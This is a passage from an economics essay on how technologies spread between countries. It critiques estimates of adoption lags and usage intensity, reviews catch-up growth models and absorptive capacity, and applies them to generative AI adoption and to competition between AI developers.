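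The remaining estimates also have problems. Comin and Hobijn's shared curve fits the telegraph and passenger railways badly in many countries, because American use of both eventually fell and the procedure imposes the American trend on countries where use had not yet fallen. They also tested their method on simulated data and recovered the true lags to within about two weeks on average. But they generated those data with their own model, so the test shows that the method works if every country follows the model's curve, which is the assumption most in doubt.

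Some of the later dates seem to reflect when the records start. In Fink and colleagues' results for tractors, the median lag, the 90th percentile and the 99th percentile are all 69 years, which puts the arrival of tractors in about half of the 86 countries in 1961. Fertiliser has a different invention date, but its estimated arrival is also 1961 in about half of its countries. The equation can't date an arrival later than the first observation, because a negative number has no logarithm. Most likely, both data series start around 1961 and many estimates hit that limit.

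The estimate for electric cars has the same problem. The average lag of 37 years, counted from 1973, puts their arrival in 2010, the first year of the data.

Negative lags matter more for the newest technologies. Accepting estimated adoption dates up to ten years before invention makes little difference to the telegraph's average lag of 51 years. For 4G, ten years is five times the average lag, and at least a tenth of the countries have estimated adoption dates before its launch in Norway in 2009. Only 39% of the estimates for 2G, 3G and 4G were usable. The data for these networks count people within range of a signal, a number that stops growing once everyone has coverage. A flat curve leads to an early estimated adoption date, so the method probably gives countries that reached full coverage quickly dates that are too early.

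The choice of invention date can also change a lag by decades. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954 and wind power from a large Danish turbine in 1978, and they find average lags of 56 and 23 years. They suggest that infrastructure, scalability and policy may explain why solar was slower. But a chart in WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* gives 1954 as the year of solar's prototype and 1978 as the year wind power reached the market. Solar reached the market in 1983. Counting from 1983 shortens its lag to 27 years and removes most of the difference between solar and wind.

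The same inconsistency makes recent technologies seem to have spread faster than they did. Fink and colleagues count cellphones from the first call and PCs from the first computer built around a microprocessor, but they count 3G and 4G from their commercial launches. Upgrading a mobile network is also easier than building the first one. The fall from 14 years for cellphones to two years for 4G therefore reflects a later starting point and an easier task as well as faster diffusion.

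Fink and colleagues write in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000, but the 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The only technologies in their results from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, and the usable estimates for these average about five years. Fifteen is closer to the average for all the technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17.

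The main finding holds despite these problems. Both teams found that lags fell from many decades to a few years, and no plausible dating error would make the telegraph's lag as short as the internet's. But a difference of a few years between two recent technologies means very little.

### Chatbots and the four-day lag

WIPO also claims that generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Qi (2026), in *The AI Era Is Here. But Will It Reach Everyone?*, puts the lag at four days, compared with 120 years for ships. WIPO plots generative AI on the same chart as the older technologies and credits Fink and colleagues' paper for the data, but that paper doesn't estimate a lag for generative AI. The opening chapter of WIPO's report instead cites *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of the chatbot's users by Chatterji and colleagues.

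It is plausible that generative AI spreads quickly between countries. A World Bank post counted 209 countries with users, based on Liu and Wang's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, which used data on website traffic and Google searches. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of the traffic at launch but only about 25% within a month. Chatbots from other countries can also spread quickly to the United States. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that the Chinese assistant DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US App Store within days of its launch in January 2025.

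But the four-day figure measures access, which a country has as soon as one person there opens the website. By that standard, a country adopted the telephone when somebody there made the first call. Comin and Hobijn's method needs a curve of total use over time, and they required more than ten yearly observations for each country. Generative AI won't have that many until the 2030s. *Measuring AI Diffusion* also points out that there are few consistent figures for how many people in each country use AI.

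The four days also start at a product launch, whereas the lag for cellphones starts ten years before Americans began to use them. If we counted from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, the lag would be about five years, close to the six for the internet. WIPO attributes ChatGPT's rapid spread to the existing internet. People could try ChatGPT in the first week because their countries had spent decades acquiring computers and internet connections. A new AI system that runs in a web browser would benefit in the same way, but one that needs robots or new factories would not.

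Use grew more slowly than access, over years rather than days. According to a later World Bank post, ChatGPT took 32 months to reach roughly 10% of the world's adults, which is still very fast.

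## How intensively countries use a technology after it arrives

A country can get a technology early and still never use much of it. This shifts its usage curve down, whereas late adoption shifts the curve to the right. In a single year the two can look identical, because either could leave a country with half as many telephones as an equally large and rich leader. Over time, a country that only started late will almost catch up, while one with permanently low use will still have half as many telephones a century later.

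### Separating late arrival from low use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separated the two shifts for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They used Comin and Hobijn's procedure, but for most technologies they took the shared trend and curvature from the United States, the United Kingdom and France together, instead of the United States alone. They then estimated each country's arrival date and constant β₁, which sets the height of its curve.

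They converted the constant into a usage intensity, *I*, with

ln I = (β₁ − β₁^W)/β₃ + (γ/2)(D − D^W)

where *W* marks the average of 17 Western countries, a group that includes Japan. β₃ is the shared curvature, *D* is the adoption lag, and γ is the yearly productivity gain from improved versions of the technology, which they set at 0.7%. The second term removes the part of the height difference that comes only from starting late. For a country 40 years behind the Western average, it raises the estimated intensity by about 15%.

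This intensity is closer to a measure of productivity than a count of machines per person, because the equation already allows for national output and wages. Comin and Mestieri interpret an intensity of 55% as meaning that a technology is 55% as productive as in the West. With their parameters, a 1% rise in intensity raises the output made with a technology by about 4.6%, other things equal, so an intensity of 50% can go with a much larger gap in the number of cars or telephones.

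Comin and Mestieri estimate that non-Western countries use technologies 47% as intensively as Western countries on average, but this is probably too high. The 47% is an average of 1,189 estimates, including 306 for Western countries, whose average is 100% by definition. Excluding those 306 lowers the non-Western figure to about 36%.

The gap between Western and other countries has narrowed in adoption lags but widened in intensity of use. For a technology invented in 1820, the trend lines give an average lag of 37 years in the West and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years. Intensity outside the West, however, fell from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to 24% for one invented in 1983, a decline of 0.5% per year.

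Divergence here means that the gap in intensity between rich and poor countries is wider for newer technologies than for older ones. It doesn't mean that poor countries' use of telephones fell further behind every year, because the model holds a country's intensity fixed for each technology. This assumption is a weakness with recent inventions. If a country is gradually catching up in its use of PCs, the model can represent that only as a late start or permanently low use.

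The trend had the same direction in all of Comin and Mestieri's checks, but its size varied. Intensity fell by 0.37% for each later year of invention when they set γ to zero, and by 0.89% when they estimated a parameter they otherwise took from earlier research.

They couldn't explain the divergence. Geography has hardly changed, and they say institutions have become more similar in quality across countries. Newer technologies in the sample also don't seem to need more capital than older ones.

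### How low use becomes low income

Comin and Mestieri then simulated how much of the income gap between the West and the rest of the world these trends could produce. They assumed that the technology frontier raised income per person by 0.2% a year until 1765, when James Watt developed his steam engine, and by 2% a year after that. They calculated incomes for each group of countries from its trends in lags and intensity.

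If growth, lags and intensity are all steady, the income gap is

ln(gap) = g · ΔD − ln(I)/(1 − α)

where *g* is here the growth rate of income, ΔD is the extra years that followers wait, and α is 0.3. The first part is the rule that a gap equals growth times delay. Before the Industrial Revolution, that part was tiny. A wait of 42.5 extra years at 0.2% growth makes the West only 9% richer. An intensity of 55% makes it about 2.4 times as rich, so low use accounts for nearly all of the simulated starting gap of 2.5 to one.

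The same adoption lag produces a much larger income gap when the frontier grows faster. At 2% growth, a lag of 42.5 years means a gap of 2.3 to one. Comin and Mestieri ran a version of their model in which the frontier accelerated but lags and intensity stayed at their initial levels, and the income gap still grew by a factor of 2.1 by 2000. This may be the paper's most useful result for a takeoff forecast, because it suggests that a faster frontier can widen the gap between countries even if diffusion doesn't change.

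In the full simulation, shrinking lags help the followers and falling intensity hurts them. If only the lags had changed, the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. If only intensity had changed, the gap would have grown 3.5-fold. With both changes, it grew 2.95-fold, compared with 3.9-fold in the historical data. Comin and Mestieri divide 2.95 by 3.9 and conclude that diffusion accounts for about 75% of the divergence.

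The effects take decades to appear. Western growth stays near its old rate until about 1830, which is 65 years after the frontier accelerates, and reaches 2% only by 1900. Elsewhere growth takes off around 1870 and is still 1.5% in 2000. The delay comes partly from the adoption lag and partly from the time a new technology needs to grow into a large share of the economy.

The simulation ends with a gap of 7.4 to one, very close to the actual 7.2, but this is partly luck. The simulated gap starts too wide (2.5 instead of 1.9) and then widens too little. The simulation also gives Western growth of 0.80% a year from 1820 to 1913, a third below the 1.21% in the data.

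As with Comin and Hobijn's estimate, part of the link could run from income to technology. The basic equation assumes that demand for technology rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri instead estimated how demand responds to income, they found that it rose 1.6 to 2 times as fast as income, and the simulated gap grew 2.62-fold instead of 2.95-fold. The small difference is reassuring, but they used data from three rich countries, and demand might respond differently in poor ones.

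### Newer technologies in the WIPO data

Fink and colleagues applied almost the same method to their 31 technologies. Average intensity in developing economies was about 43% of the level in advanced ones. They report 53%, but that average includes the advanced economies. Among technologies invented before 1990, intensity in developing economies was 0.29% lower for each later year of invention. Among the three invented later, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, it was 1.2% higher for each later year, which Fink and colleagues interpret as convergence.

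The averages for individual technologies are more irregular than either trend. The averages below include the advanced economies with usable estimates, so the figures for developing economies alone would be further from 100%.

| Technology | Invention date used | Intensity in Comin and Mestieri | Intensity in Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 75% | 62% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 34% | 28% |
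| Cars | 1885 | 27% | 24% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 30% | 57% |
| Fertiliser | 1910 | 38% | 95% |
| PCs | 1973 | 55% | 50% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 48% | 43% |
| Wind power | 1978 | – | 99% |
| Internet | 1983 | 47% | 44% |
| 2G | 1991 | – | 110% |
| 3G | 2001 | – | 98% |
| 4G | 2009 | – | 135% |

The gap is widest for telephones and cars and narrower for PCs and the internet, so a steady decline over two centuries describes the data only roughly. Comin and Mestieri also considered a single drop around 1860, but a straight line fitted better.

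Some of the estimates are also fragile. The estimate for fertiliser is 38% in one study and 95% in the other. Comin and Mestieri had usable estimates for 92 countries, while Fink and colleagues had them for only 20.

The evidence for convergence is weaker still, because the data for 2G, 3G and 4G measure coverage rather than use. Someone who lives near a mast but has no phone counts the same as someone who streams video. Intensity is 43% for cellphones in the older data, which measure use, but 110% for 2G, a cellphone technology measured by coverage. What Fink and colleagues call leapfrogging may only show that developing countries have built mobile networks.

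Wind power is a better example of a small gap, since its data measure the electricity that turbines generate. But that result comes from just 32 countries, and solar power, also measured by generation, has an intensity of 81%.

### Measuring use in years behind the leader

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses a simpler measure that needs no fitted curve. A country's usage lag is the number of years since the United States last used as little of a technology per person as that country does now. *Technology Diffusion: Measurement, Causes and Consequences* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) gives the example of Uruguay, which produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years.

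The calculation needs only one figure for Uruguay and a long series for the United States. But it combines the two shifts that the curves separate, so we can't tell whether Uruguay got electricity late or uses less of it. And because the usage lag is measured in time, a short lag can mean a large difference in use if use of the technology is growing fast.

Comin and colleagues studied the use of ten technologies across 185 countries and found that many countries lagged the United States by several decades. In 1970, 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908. Countries that were far behind in one technology were usually far behind in others, even decades later. For example, those with long lags in electricity use in 1950 tended to have long lags in PC use in 2002.

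Four countries were clear exceptions. South Korea was 48 years behind in electricity in 1950 but only two years behind in PCs in 2002, and Singapore's lag fell from 42 years to zero. Ireland and Hong Kong also nearly caught up. A long history of low use makes low use of the next technology more likely, but some countries have caught up within about 50 years.

The United States wasn't always ahead either. In 2000, people in 28 of 145 countries used cellphones more than Americans did.

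### How many people use AI

The United States is also behind many countries in AI use. In *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts with anonymised data from its own products and adjusts them for each country's devices, operating systems, internet access and population.

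In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI, compared with 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Microsoft Report: Global Working-Age AI Adoption Reaches 18.8%* (2026). Singapore (64.3%), Ireland (close to 50%) and South Korea (40.6%), three of the four countries that escaped their long electricity lags, were all ahead of the United States. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, according to the Thai news service RYT9's *Microsoft Reveals Generative AI Use Still Rising Worldwide* (2026).

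Microsoft also compares the Global North, roughly the developed countries, with the Global South. *Global AI adoption in 2025* puts AI adoption in the North at 24.7% in the second half of 2025. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that the gap had widened by 1.5 percentage points by the first quarter of 2026, which implies about 14.1% for the South in the second half of 2025.

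| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | South relative to North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

The gap has widened in percentage points, and Microsoft and the press describe it as a widening divide, but the ratio has hardly changed. Comin and Mestieri's intensity is a ratio, so by their kind of measure there has been almost no divergence over these few months. The resemblance between 56% and the historical averages doesn't mean much, because Microsoft's figures count people instead of the amount they use, and don't adjust for income.

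Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists other limits. The data cover only selected websites and apps and leave out AI features inside other software. Countries with too little data get a regional average, and the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain.

Counting users also fails to measure how much each person uses AI. Someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months counts as much as a programmer who works with one all day. Comin and Mestieri's 2013 survey found the same flaw in older studies of firms, which treated a company as an adopter whether one worker used a technology or all of them did.

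The AI developer Anthropic measures how much each country uses AI, but only for its own chatbot, Claude. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a value of 1 means average use per working-age person. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report lists values of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Some of that difference may reflect Claude's popularity compared with other chatbots, so it may not match the gap in overall AI use.

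In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that GDP per person explained the differences between countries well in data from November 2025. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes this. Income can't be the whole explanation, at least for Microsoft's broader measure, since the United States is richer than France but a smaller share of its people use AI. Claude use has also become slightly more concentrated. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48% between the January report and the next one.

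### Low intensity in a takeoff

If a new AI system became available everywhere on the same day, countries would still gain very different amounts from it. Suppose it makes each worker who uses it 10% more productive, and the share of workers using it matches Microsoft's figure for the whole working-age population. Output would rise by about 2.9% in the North and 1.6% in the South. The difference would be greater if users in the North also used it for more of their work.

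The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* attributes differences in what countries gain from AI to weaknesses in electricity, internet connections, data, skills, management and institutions. A better model removes few of these obstacles by itself. It might make up for some missing skills, but it still needs electricity and an organisation willing to change its working practices.

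Under Comin and Mestieri's formula, a country that received every technology immediately but had an intensity of 47% would end up with about a third of the leader's income. Faster growth at the frontier doesn't change that ratio, but it does widen the income gap caused by any given delay. Immediate access would therefore prevent the part of the gap that grows during a takeoff, but not the part due to low use. This assumes that intensity stays fixed as technology improves, which may not be true of AI systems that need less and less skill to operate.

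Low use also leaves developers with less revenue to spend on chips and researchers, and with less deployment data, the records of what people ask for and where a model fails, which could help them improve the next one. But both depend on use across a developer's whole market. American developers can sell to people in Singapore and Ireland, so the United States' 21st place is a poor measure of how well they can finance their research. National intensity is a better guide to which countries' economies gain from AI than to which developers stay ahead.

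Even for that purpose, counting people may become less informative. In its January report, Anthropic found that automated use made up most of the traffic from businesses and programmers who connect their own software to Claude. A company with ten employees and thousands of AI agents would add at most ten people to Microsoft's count.

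## When followers catch up and when they fall behind

A country that is far behind the leader has more to copy, but it may also be worse at copying. Growth economists have written an equation for each idea, and the two equations look almost the same. In the first, every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, but in the second, a follower that learns too slowly falls further behind forever.

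The first idea goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whose *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) disputed Karl Marx's claim that less developed countries will follow the path of industrial ones. Gerschenkron agreed that Germany had broadly followed England's path in the later nineteenth century, but he argued that a backward country can develop differently, and at a different speed, because it is backward. One reason is that it can borrow technology that England had to invent, which economists call the advantage of backwardness. But Gerschenkron didn't think borrowing was enough. The more backward the country, the more its new industries relied on special institutions for capital and guidance.

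### Closing a fixed share of the gap

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) introduced the equation that most later work builds on. The paper starts with American farmers. Those with more education took up new methods earlier, probably because they could tell promising ideas from bad ones in the farm journals. Those with less education sensibly waited until a method had worked for their friends.

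In their first model, the technology in use is a fixed number of years behind the frontier, and education reduces that number. They found this unsatisfactory because firms ought to hurry more when they have more to gain. So in their second model a follower closes a fixed fraction *c* of the gap each year:

dA/dt = c · (F − A)

Here *A* is the follower's technology, *F* is the frontier, and *c* rises with education. Nelson and Phelps defined *F* as the technology that would be in use if diffusion were instantaneous. Later economists usually define it as the leading country's level of technology.

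Suppose the frontier grows at rate *g* and the follower does no research of its own. Let *x* be the follower's level as a share of the leader's. Copying raises *x* by c(1 − x) a year, and the leader's own growth lowers it by gx, so

dx/dt = c(1 − x) − gx

The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which gives

x = c/(c + g)

A follower below this level grows faster than the leader, and one above it grows more slowly. Both end up growing at rate *g*, however small *c* is, and a lower *c* only lowers the level at which they settle.

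This expression is the same as Eaton and Kortum's weight ε/(ε + g), the share of a country's ideas that have reached another country. If each of the leader's ideas has a constant yearly chance *c* of arriving, the follower receives a fraction *c* of the missing ideas every year, which is Nelson and Phelps's equation. Eaton and Kortum apply the rule to ideas, whereas Nelson and Phelps apply it to the level of technology.

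Nelson and Phelps also showed that education is worth more when technology advances faster. If the frontier stood still, every follower would eventually reach it, and a higher *c* would only get it there sooner. If the frontier keeps moving, a 1% rise in *c* raises the follower's long-run level by g/(c + g) percent. That is about 0.3% if *c* is 5% and *g* is 2%, but close to 1% if the frontier moves much faster than the follower learns.

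### When distance slows copying

The equation implies implausibly fast growth for very poor countries. A follower with *c* at 5% and a tenth of the leader's technology would grow by 45% a year. No country has grown at anything like that rate.

One explanation is that *c* is tiny in poor countries. Another is that a large gap makes copying harder, because the leader's methods assume skills and machines that the follower doesn't have. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, explored this with a logistic form of the equation, which multiplies the rate of copying by the follower's relative level:

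dA/dt = c · (A/F) · (F − A)

The extra factor, A/F, hardly matters for a follower near the frontier, where it is close to 1, but it cuts the yearly gain by 90% for a follower at a tenth of the frontier. The follower's growth rate is now c(1 − x), so it can never exceed c. If the leader grows faster than c, the follower cannot keep up, however far behind it is.

The relative level now changes according to

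dx/dt = x · [c(1 − x) − g]

If *c* is greater than *g*, the follower settles at *x* = 1 − *g*/*c*. If *c* is smaller than *g*, the term in brackets is negative at every level and *x* shrinks towards zero.

For example, a leader grows at 2% a year, and two followers start at a quarter of its level and do no research. One follower has a *c* of 5% and the other has a *c* of 1.5%.

| | c = 5%, Nelson–Phelps | c = 5%, logistic | c = 1.5%, Nelson–Phelps | c = 1.5%, logistic |
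|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial yearly growth | 15% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Level after 10 years | 48% | 29% | 30% | 23% |
| Level after 50 years | 70% | 46% | 40% | 17% |
| Level after 100 years | 71% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| Final level | 71% | 60% | 43% | 0% |

For the faster learner, the choice of equation affects the speed of catching up more than the final level, but for the slower learner it determines whether there is any catching up. Even in the last column, the follower's technology improves by about 80% over 50 years, while the leader's improves by 170%.

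The slower learner can keep up if it does a little research of its own. If its own discoveries add 1% a year, copying only has to supply the other 1% needed to match the leader's 2% growth. In the logistic form, its final level rises from zero to a third of the leader's. In general, a follower avoids permanent decline relative to the leader if *c* plus its own rate of innovation is greater than *g*.

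A takeoff would raise the leader's growth rate, which is the other side of that inequality. If that rate rose from 2% to 6%, the faster learner would also be below the threshold in the logistic form, even though it copied as well as before. In the Nelson–Phelps form, it would fall from 71% of the leader's level to 45% and stay there. So a forecaster who takes *c* from a period of slow growth also has to decide which of these two equations holds.

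Benhabib and Spiegel traced the difference to the cost of imitation. If copying becomes almost free for a follower that is far enough behind, perhaps because it can start with the simplest and best-known methods, its growth rate will always eventually match the leader's. If the cost never drops below some minimum, the follower can copy only so fast, and a fast enough leader will outpace it.

### Looking for the threshold

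To test which form fit the data better, Benhabib and Spiegel combined them in one equation with an extra parameter *s*. The equation takes the Nelson–Phelps form when *s* is −1 and the logistic form when *s* is 1. A threshold exists only if *s* is above zero. They fitted the equation to productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and measured how well a country can learn and innovate by the average schooling of people over 25.

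They estimated *s* at 2.3 in one version and 3.2 in another, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.9. Both estimates are more than two standard errors away from −1, which is fairly good evidence against the Nelson–Phelps form. The evidence for a threshold is weaker, because the estimates are only about 1.7 standard errors above zero, and it weakens a bit more if average schooling over the whole period replaces schooling in 1960.

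Benhabib and Spiegel's preferred version puts the threshold at 1.78 years of schooling in 1960, and 27 countries were below it. Over the next 35 years, productivity in 22 of them grew more slowly than in the United States. The five exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had more schooling and the model ties a country's rate of innovation to its schooling. Only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. The published chapter (Benhabib and Spiegel 2005) also reports the result of 22 out of 27.

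The success rate of 22 out of 27 overstates how well schooling in 1960 predicted which countries would fall behind. The 2002 draft contrasts this rate with the whole sample, in which it counts 49 of 84 countries growing faster than the United States. But the growth rates listed in the same draft put only 32 countries ahead of the United States. Most countries therefore fell behind, including 81% of those below the threshold and 52% of those above it. Some of the countries above it, such as Switzerland and Canada, were already close to the American level and had little left to copy, so their slow growth doesn't count against the model.

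The equation is also biased towards predicting divergence because it uses the logarithm of years of schooling, which is negative for anything under one year. Twelve of the 27 countries were below one year, and for them the preferred version predicts shrinking productivity regardless of how much they could copy. Productivity did shrink in five of the twelve. A version with an added constant fits the data considerably better, but its estimated effect of schooling on innovation is negative, and it does not imply a threshold.

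Research on foreign investment also supports a threshold. Xu (2000), in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, studied American multinationals in 40 countries from 1966 to 1994. The technology these firms transferred raised productivity in developed countries but not in less developed ones, and Xu found that a country needed a minimum level of human capital to benefit. This evidence is useful because it is based on data on technology transfer rather than a country's distance to the leader.

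Economists still disagree about which form to use. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, returned to a model in which copying gets easier as a country falls behind, so every country ends up growing at the frontier's rate. Poor schooling, weak management and unsuitable technology lower a country's level but not its long-run growth. They also point out that the distribution of income between countries has been largely stable since the 1950s, with only a small increase in spread, which is hard to reconcile with a large group of countries falling ever further behind.

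Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* gives more weight to the disadvantages of backwardness. In one model it describes, the further behind a country is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up. In another, firms in backward countries cannot borrow enough to pay for new technology. Skilled people may also leave less advanced places. When American states spend more on research education, the states closest to the frontier gain most, and nearly 40% of the total effect comes from skilled people moving there from less advanced states.

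It seems safest to assume that the threshold may exist but that its location is unknown. The country data are good evidence against unlimited catch-up growth, but much weaker evidence that any country is falling behind permanently, because 35 years is short compared with the time these equations take to settle and because *c* can change. Most of the 27 countries left the danger zone by sending more children to school.

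### Research as the price of learning

In these equations, *c* is the follower's absorptive capacity, its ability to understand and use outside knowledge. The term comes from the study of firms, where Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows.

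They started from the psychology of learning. In one experiment they cite, students who knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming. The first group understood what the parts of a program were for, so they had less to learn. A firm that has worked on a problem has a similar advantage when a rival publishes a solution.

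In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. If a firm can learn from its rivals only by doing its own research, it has a reason to do more when more knowledge leaks out of other firms. This reverses economists' standard worry that firms will do less research if rivals can easily learn from it.

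A company's absorptive capacity depends on how well its employees communicate as well as on what each of them knows. Someone has to notice an outside idea and explain it to colleagues who know enough to follow. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a team whose members share one specialised language can become very good at talking to each other but bad at using outside ideas. They also argued that a firm that neglects a field early may never be able to enter it, because each year's learning builds on that of earlier years.

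Even competent engineers need time to absorb a design. *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2000) repeats an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow. When Britain gave the United States its plans for the jet engine during the Second World War, American engineers took ten months to redraw them to fit American practice, even though they were experienced and Britain withheld nothing.

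Griffith and her co-authors then measured the effect of research on learning across manufacturing industries in 12 rich countries between 1970 and 1992. For each industry and year, they treated the country with the highest total factor productivity as the frontier. They tested whether an industry grew faster when it spent more on research, which would show that research produces new ideas. They also tested whether this effect was larger when the industry was further behind the frontier, which would show that research helps to absorb existing ideas.

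They found both effects. In their preferred version without education, an industry that did no research closed about 7% of the gap to the frontier each year. One that spent 5% of its output on research closed about 12%, not counting the gains from its own discoveries. These are rare direct estimates of *c* and of how far effort can raise it.

The extra learning makes research more valuable to followers. Griffith and colleagues estimated that raising research spending by one percentage point of output added 0.42 percentage points to yearly productivity growth in the United States, almost all of it from innovation. In Finland, where manufacturing was on average about half as productive as at the frontier, the same increase added 0.95 points, more than half of it from learning. When they estimated the effect separately for each industry in each country, the median was 2.42 for industries far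 from the frontier and 0.17 for those near it.

Education worked in much the same way. Including it lowered the estimate for catching up that needed neither education nor research to 2.3% of the gap a year, which is not statistically different from zero. These countries, at least, showed little sign of an automatic advantage of backwardness. Imports helped a little with learning but not with innovation, and the published article by Griffith and colleagues also found only a small effect of trade.

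In such estimates, measurement errors can look like catching up. If statisticians understate an industry's productivity one year and get it right the next, the industry seems to start behind and then grow fast. Griffith and colleagues checked for this in a simpler version of the equation by predicting each gap from its value a year earlier, and the estimated speed of catching up rose slightly instead of falling.

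Their data can't settle the argument about thresholds. They measured the gap in logarithms, which corresponds to *s* = 0 in Benhabib and Spiegel's equation, so every follower eventually grows at the frontier's rate by assumption. All the countries were also rich enough to be well above any plausible threshold.

### What raises c for an AI developer

An AI developer needs experienced researchers before it can copy a rival, for the reasons Cohen and Levinthal give. A paper describing a training method rarely lists everything its authors tried and abandoned. Researchers who have trained large models can guess which details matter, which less experienced researchers would have to find out for themselves.

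A rival's method may need changes to work with a different model, different data or different chips, and developers usually learn which changes work by running experiments, which take computing power. Estimates of the cost of catching up can easily omit these experiments. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported the cost of its V3 model in December 2024, it counted about 2.8 million hours of chip time for the official training and left out earlier research and experiments. A competitor with enough chips for one such run but none for experiments would have a low *c*.

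A follower also has to build its own engineering infrastructure, even if the leader publishes everything, just as the jet engine plans had to be redrawn. V3's developers wrote their own low-level code so that about 2,000 chips could exchange data without wasting much time. A developer without such software gets fewer experiments from the same hardware.

DeepSeek also ran an experiment in January 2025 that comes close to comparing innovation with imitation. It tried two ways of teaching reasoning to a medium-sized model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released. The model scored 47% on a hard American school mathematics contest after trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and 73% after training on answers written by R1, DeepSeek's own much larger reasoning model. DeepSeek concluded that learning from a stronger model was economical and effective, but that going beyond the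 strongest models might still require bigger ones and more trial and error.

This is an almost pure example of the advantage of backwardness, although it comes from one pair of training runs. As in the equations, copying adds less and less as a follower approaches the leader, and the remaining progress has to come from the follower's own research.

The wider record of Chinese developers is compatible with either equation. Epoch AI estimates that they lag by seven months on average, which suggests that they have plenty of absorptive capacity. But a follower barely above the threshold can keep a steady distance for years, just as one safely above it can, so we can't infer from the average lag what would happen if the leader sped up. Data on whether the lag grew or shrank each time the frontier accelerated would be more informative.

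### Do AI research assistants help followers more?

AI systems that do research could raise both *c* and *g*. In both equations, the follower's final level relative to the leader depends only on the ratio of *c* to *g*, so AI would change that level only if it raised one rate by a larger factor than the other. If AI assistants doubled both the leader's rate of progress and the follower's speed of learning, the follower would reach the same relative level as before in half the time.

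There are good reasons to expect AI assistants to help followers more than leaders. An assistant trained on a field's papers and code has some of the knowledge that a less experienced team lacks, so buying access to it is a little like hiring people. The follower's task also suits AI well. The follower knows that the result is possible, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and can check its progress against the leader's published scores, while the leader has to search without knowing whether there is anything to find. If AI is better at solving well-defined problems than at choosing which problems to work on, it should speed up imitation more than invention.

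On the other hand, the leader may keep its best assistant for itself. A follower that rents last year's system then competes with a leader that uses this year's, and the leader's advantage in tools grows with its advantage in models. Assistants also need computing power, so the developer with the most chips can run the most of them. By Cohen and Levinthal's argument, the follower is also at a disadvantage because a team needs to know a good deal to judge whether an AI system's proposal is worth testing.

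Automation could also make it harder for competitors to acquire a leading developer's tacit knowledge by hiring its staff, because the developer may need fewer researchers, or its researchers may no longer understand in detail how its systems were improved. The know-how would then be inside the AI system, and rivals could get almost none of it without stealing the model, which would give them all of it.

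In the earlier example, the faster learner has *c* at 5% and *g* at 2%. If assistants tripled *g* but only doubled *c*, its final level would drop from 71% to 63% in the Nelson–Phelps form and from 60% to 40% in the logistic form. To push it below the logistic threshold, assistants would have to multiply *g* by at least two and a half times as much as they multiplied *c*. A modestly better assistant wouldn't give the leader that large an advantage, but automating most of its research while its rivals automated little of theirs might.

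A lot depends on whether the leader sells or releases its best research systems soon after it starts using them. If it does, the follower's tools are never far behind, and the arguments for followers seem stronger. If it holds them back for a year or more during a period of rapid progress, the case for the leader looks stronger to me than the historical record of fast followers would suggest.

Openly released models limit how far anyone can fall behind. A developer that does no research can download the best model that others have released, so it trails the frontier by roughly as long as that model does. This resembles Nelson and Phelps's first model, with a fixed delay that doesn't depend on *c*. Copying then has almost no minimum cost, and the logistic threshold disappears as long as some developer near the frontier keeps releasing its models. If those releases stopped, each follower would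 again depend on its own ability to learn, and the weaker ones could start to fall behind permanently.

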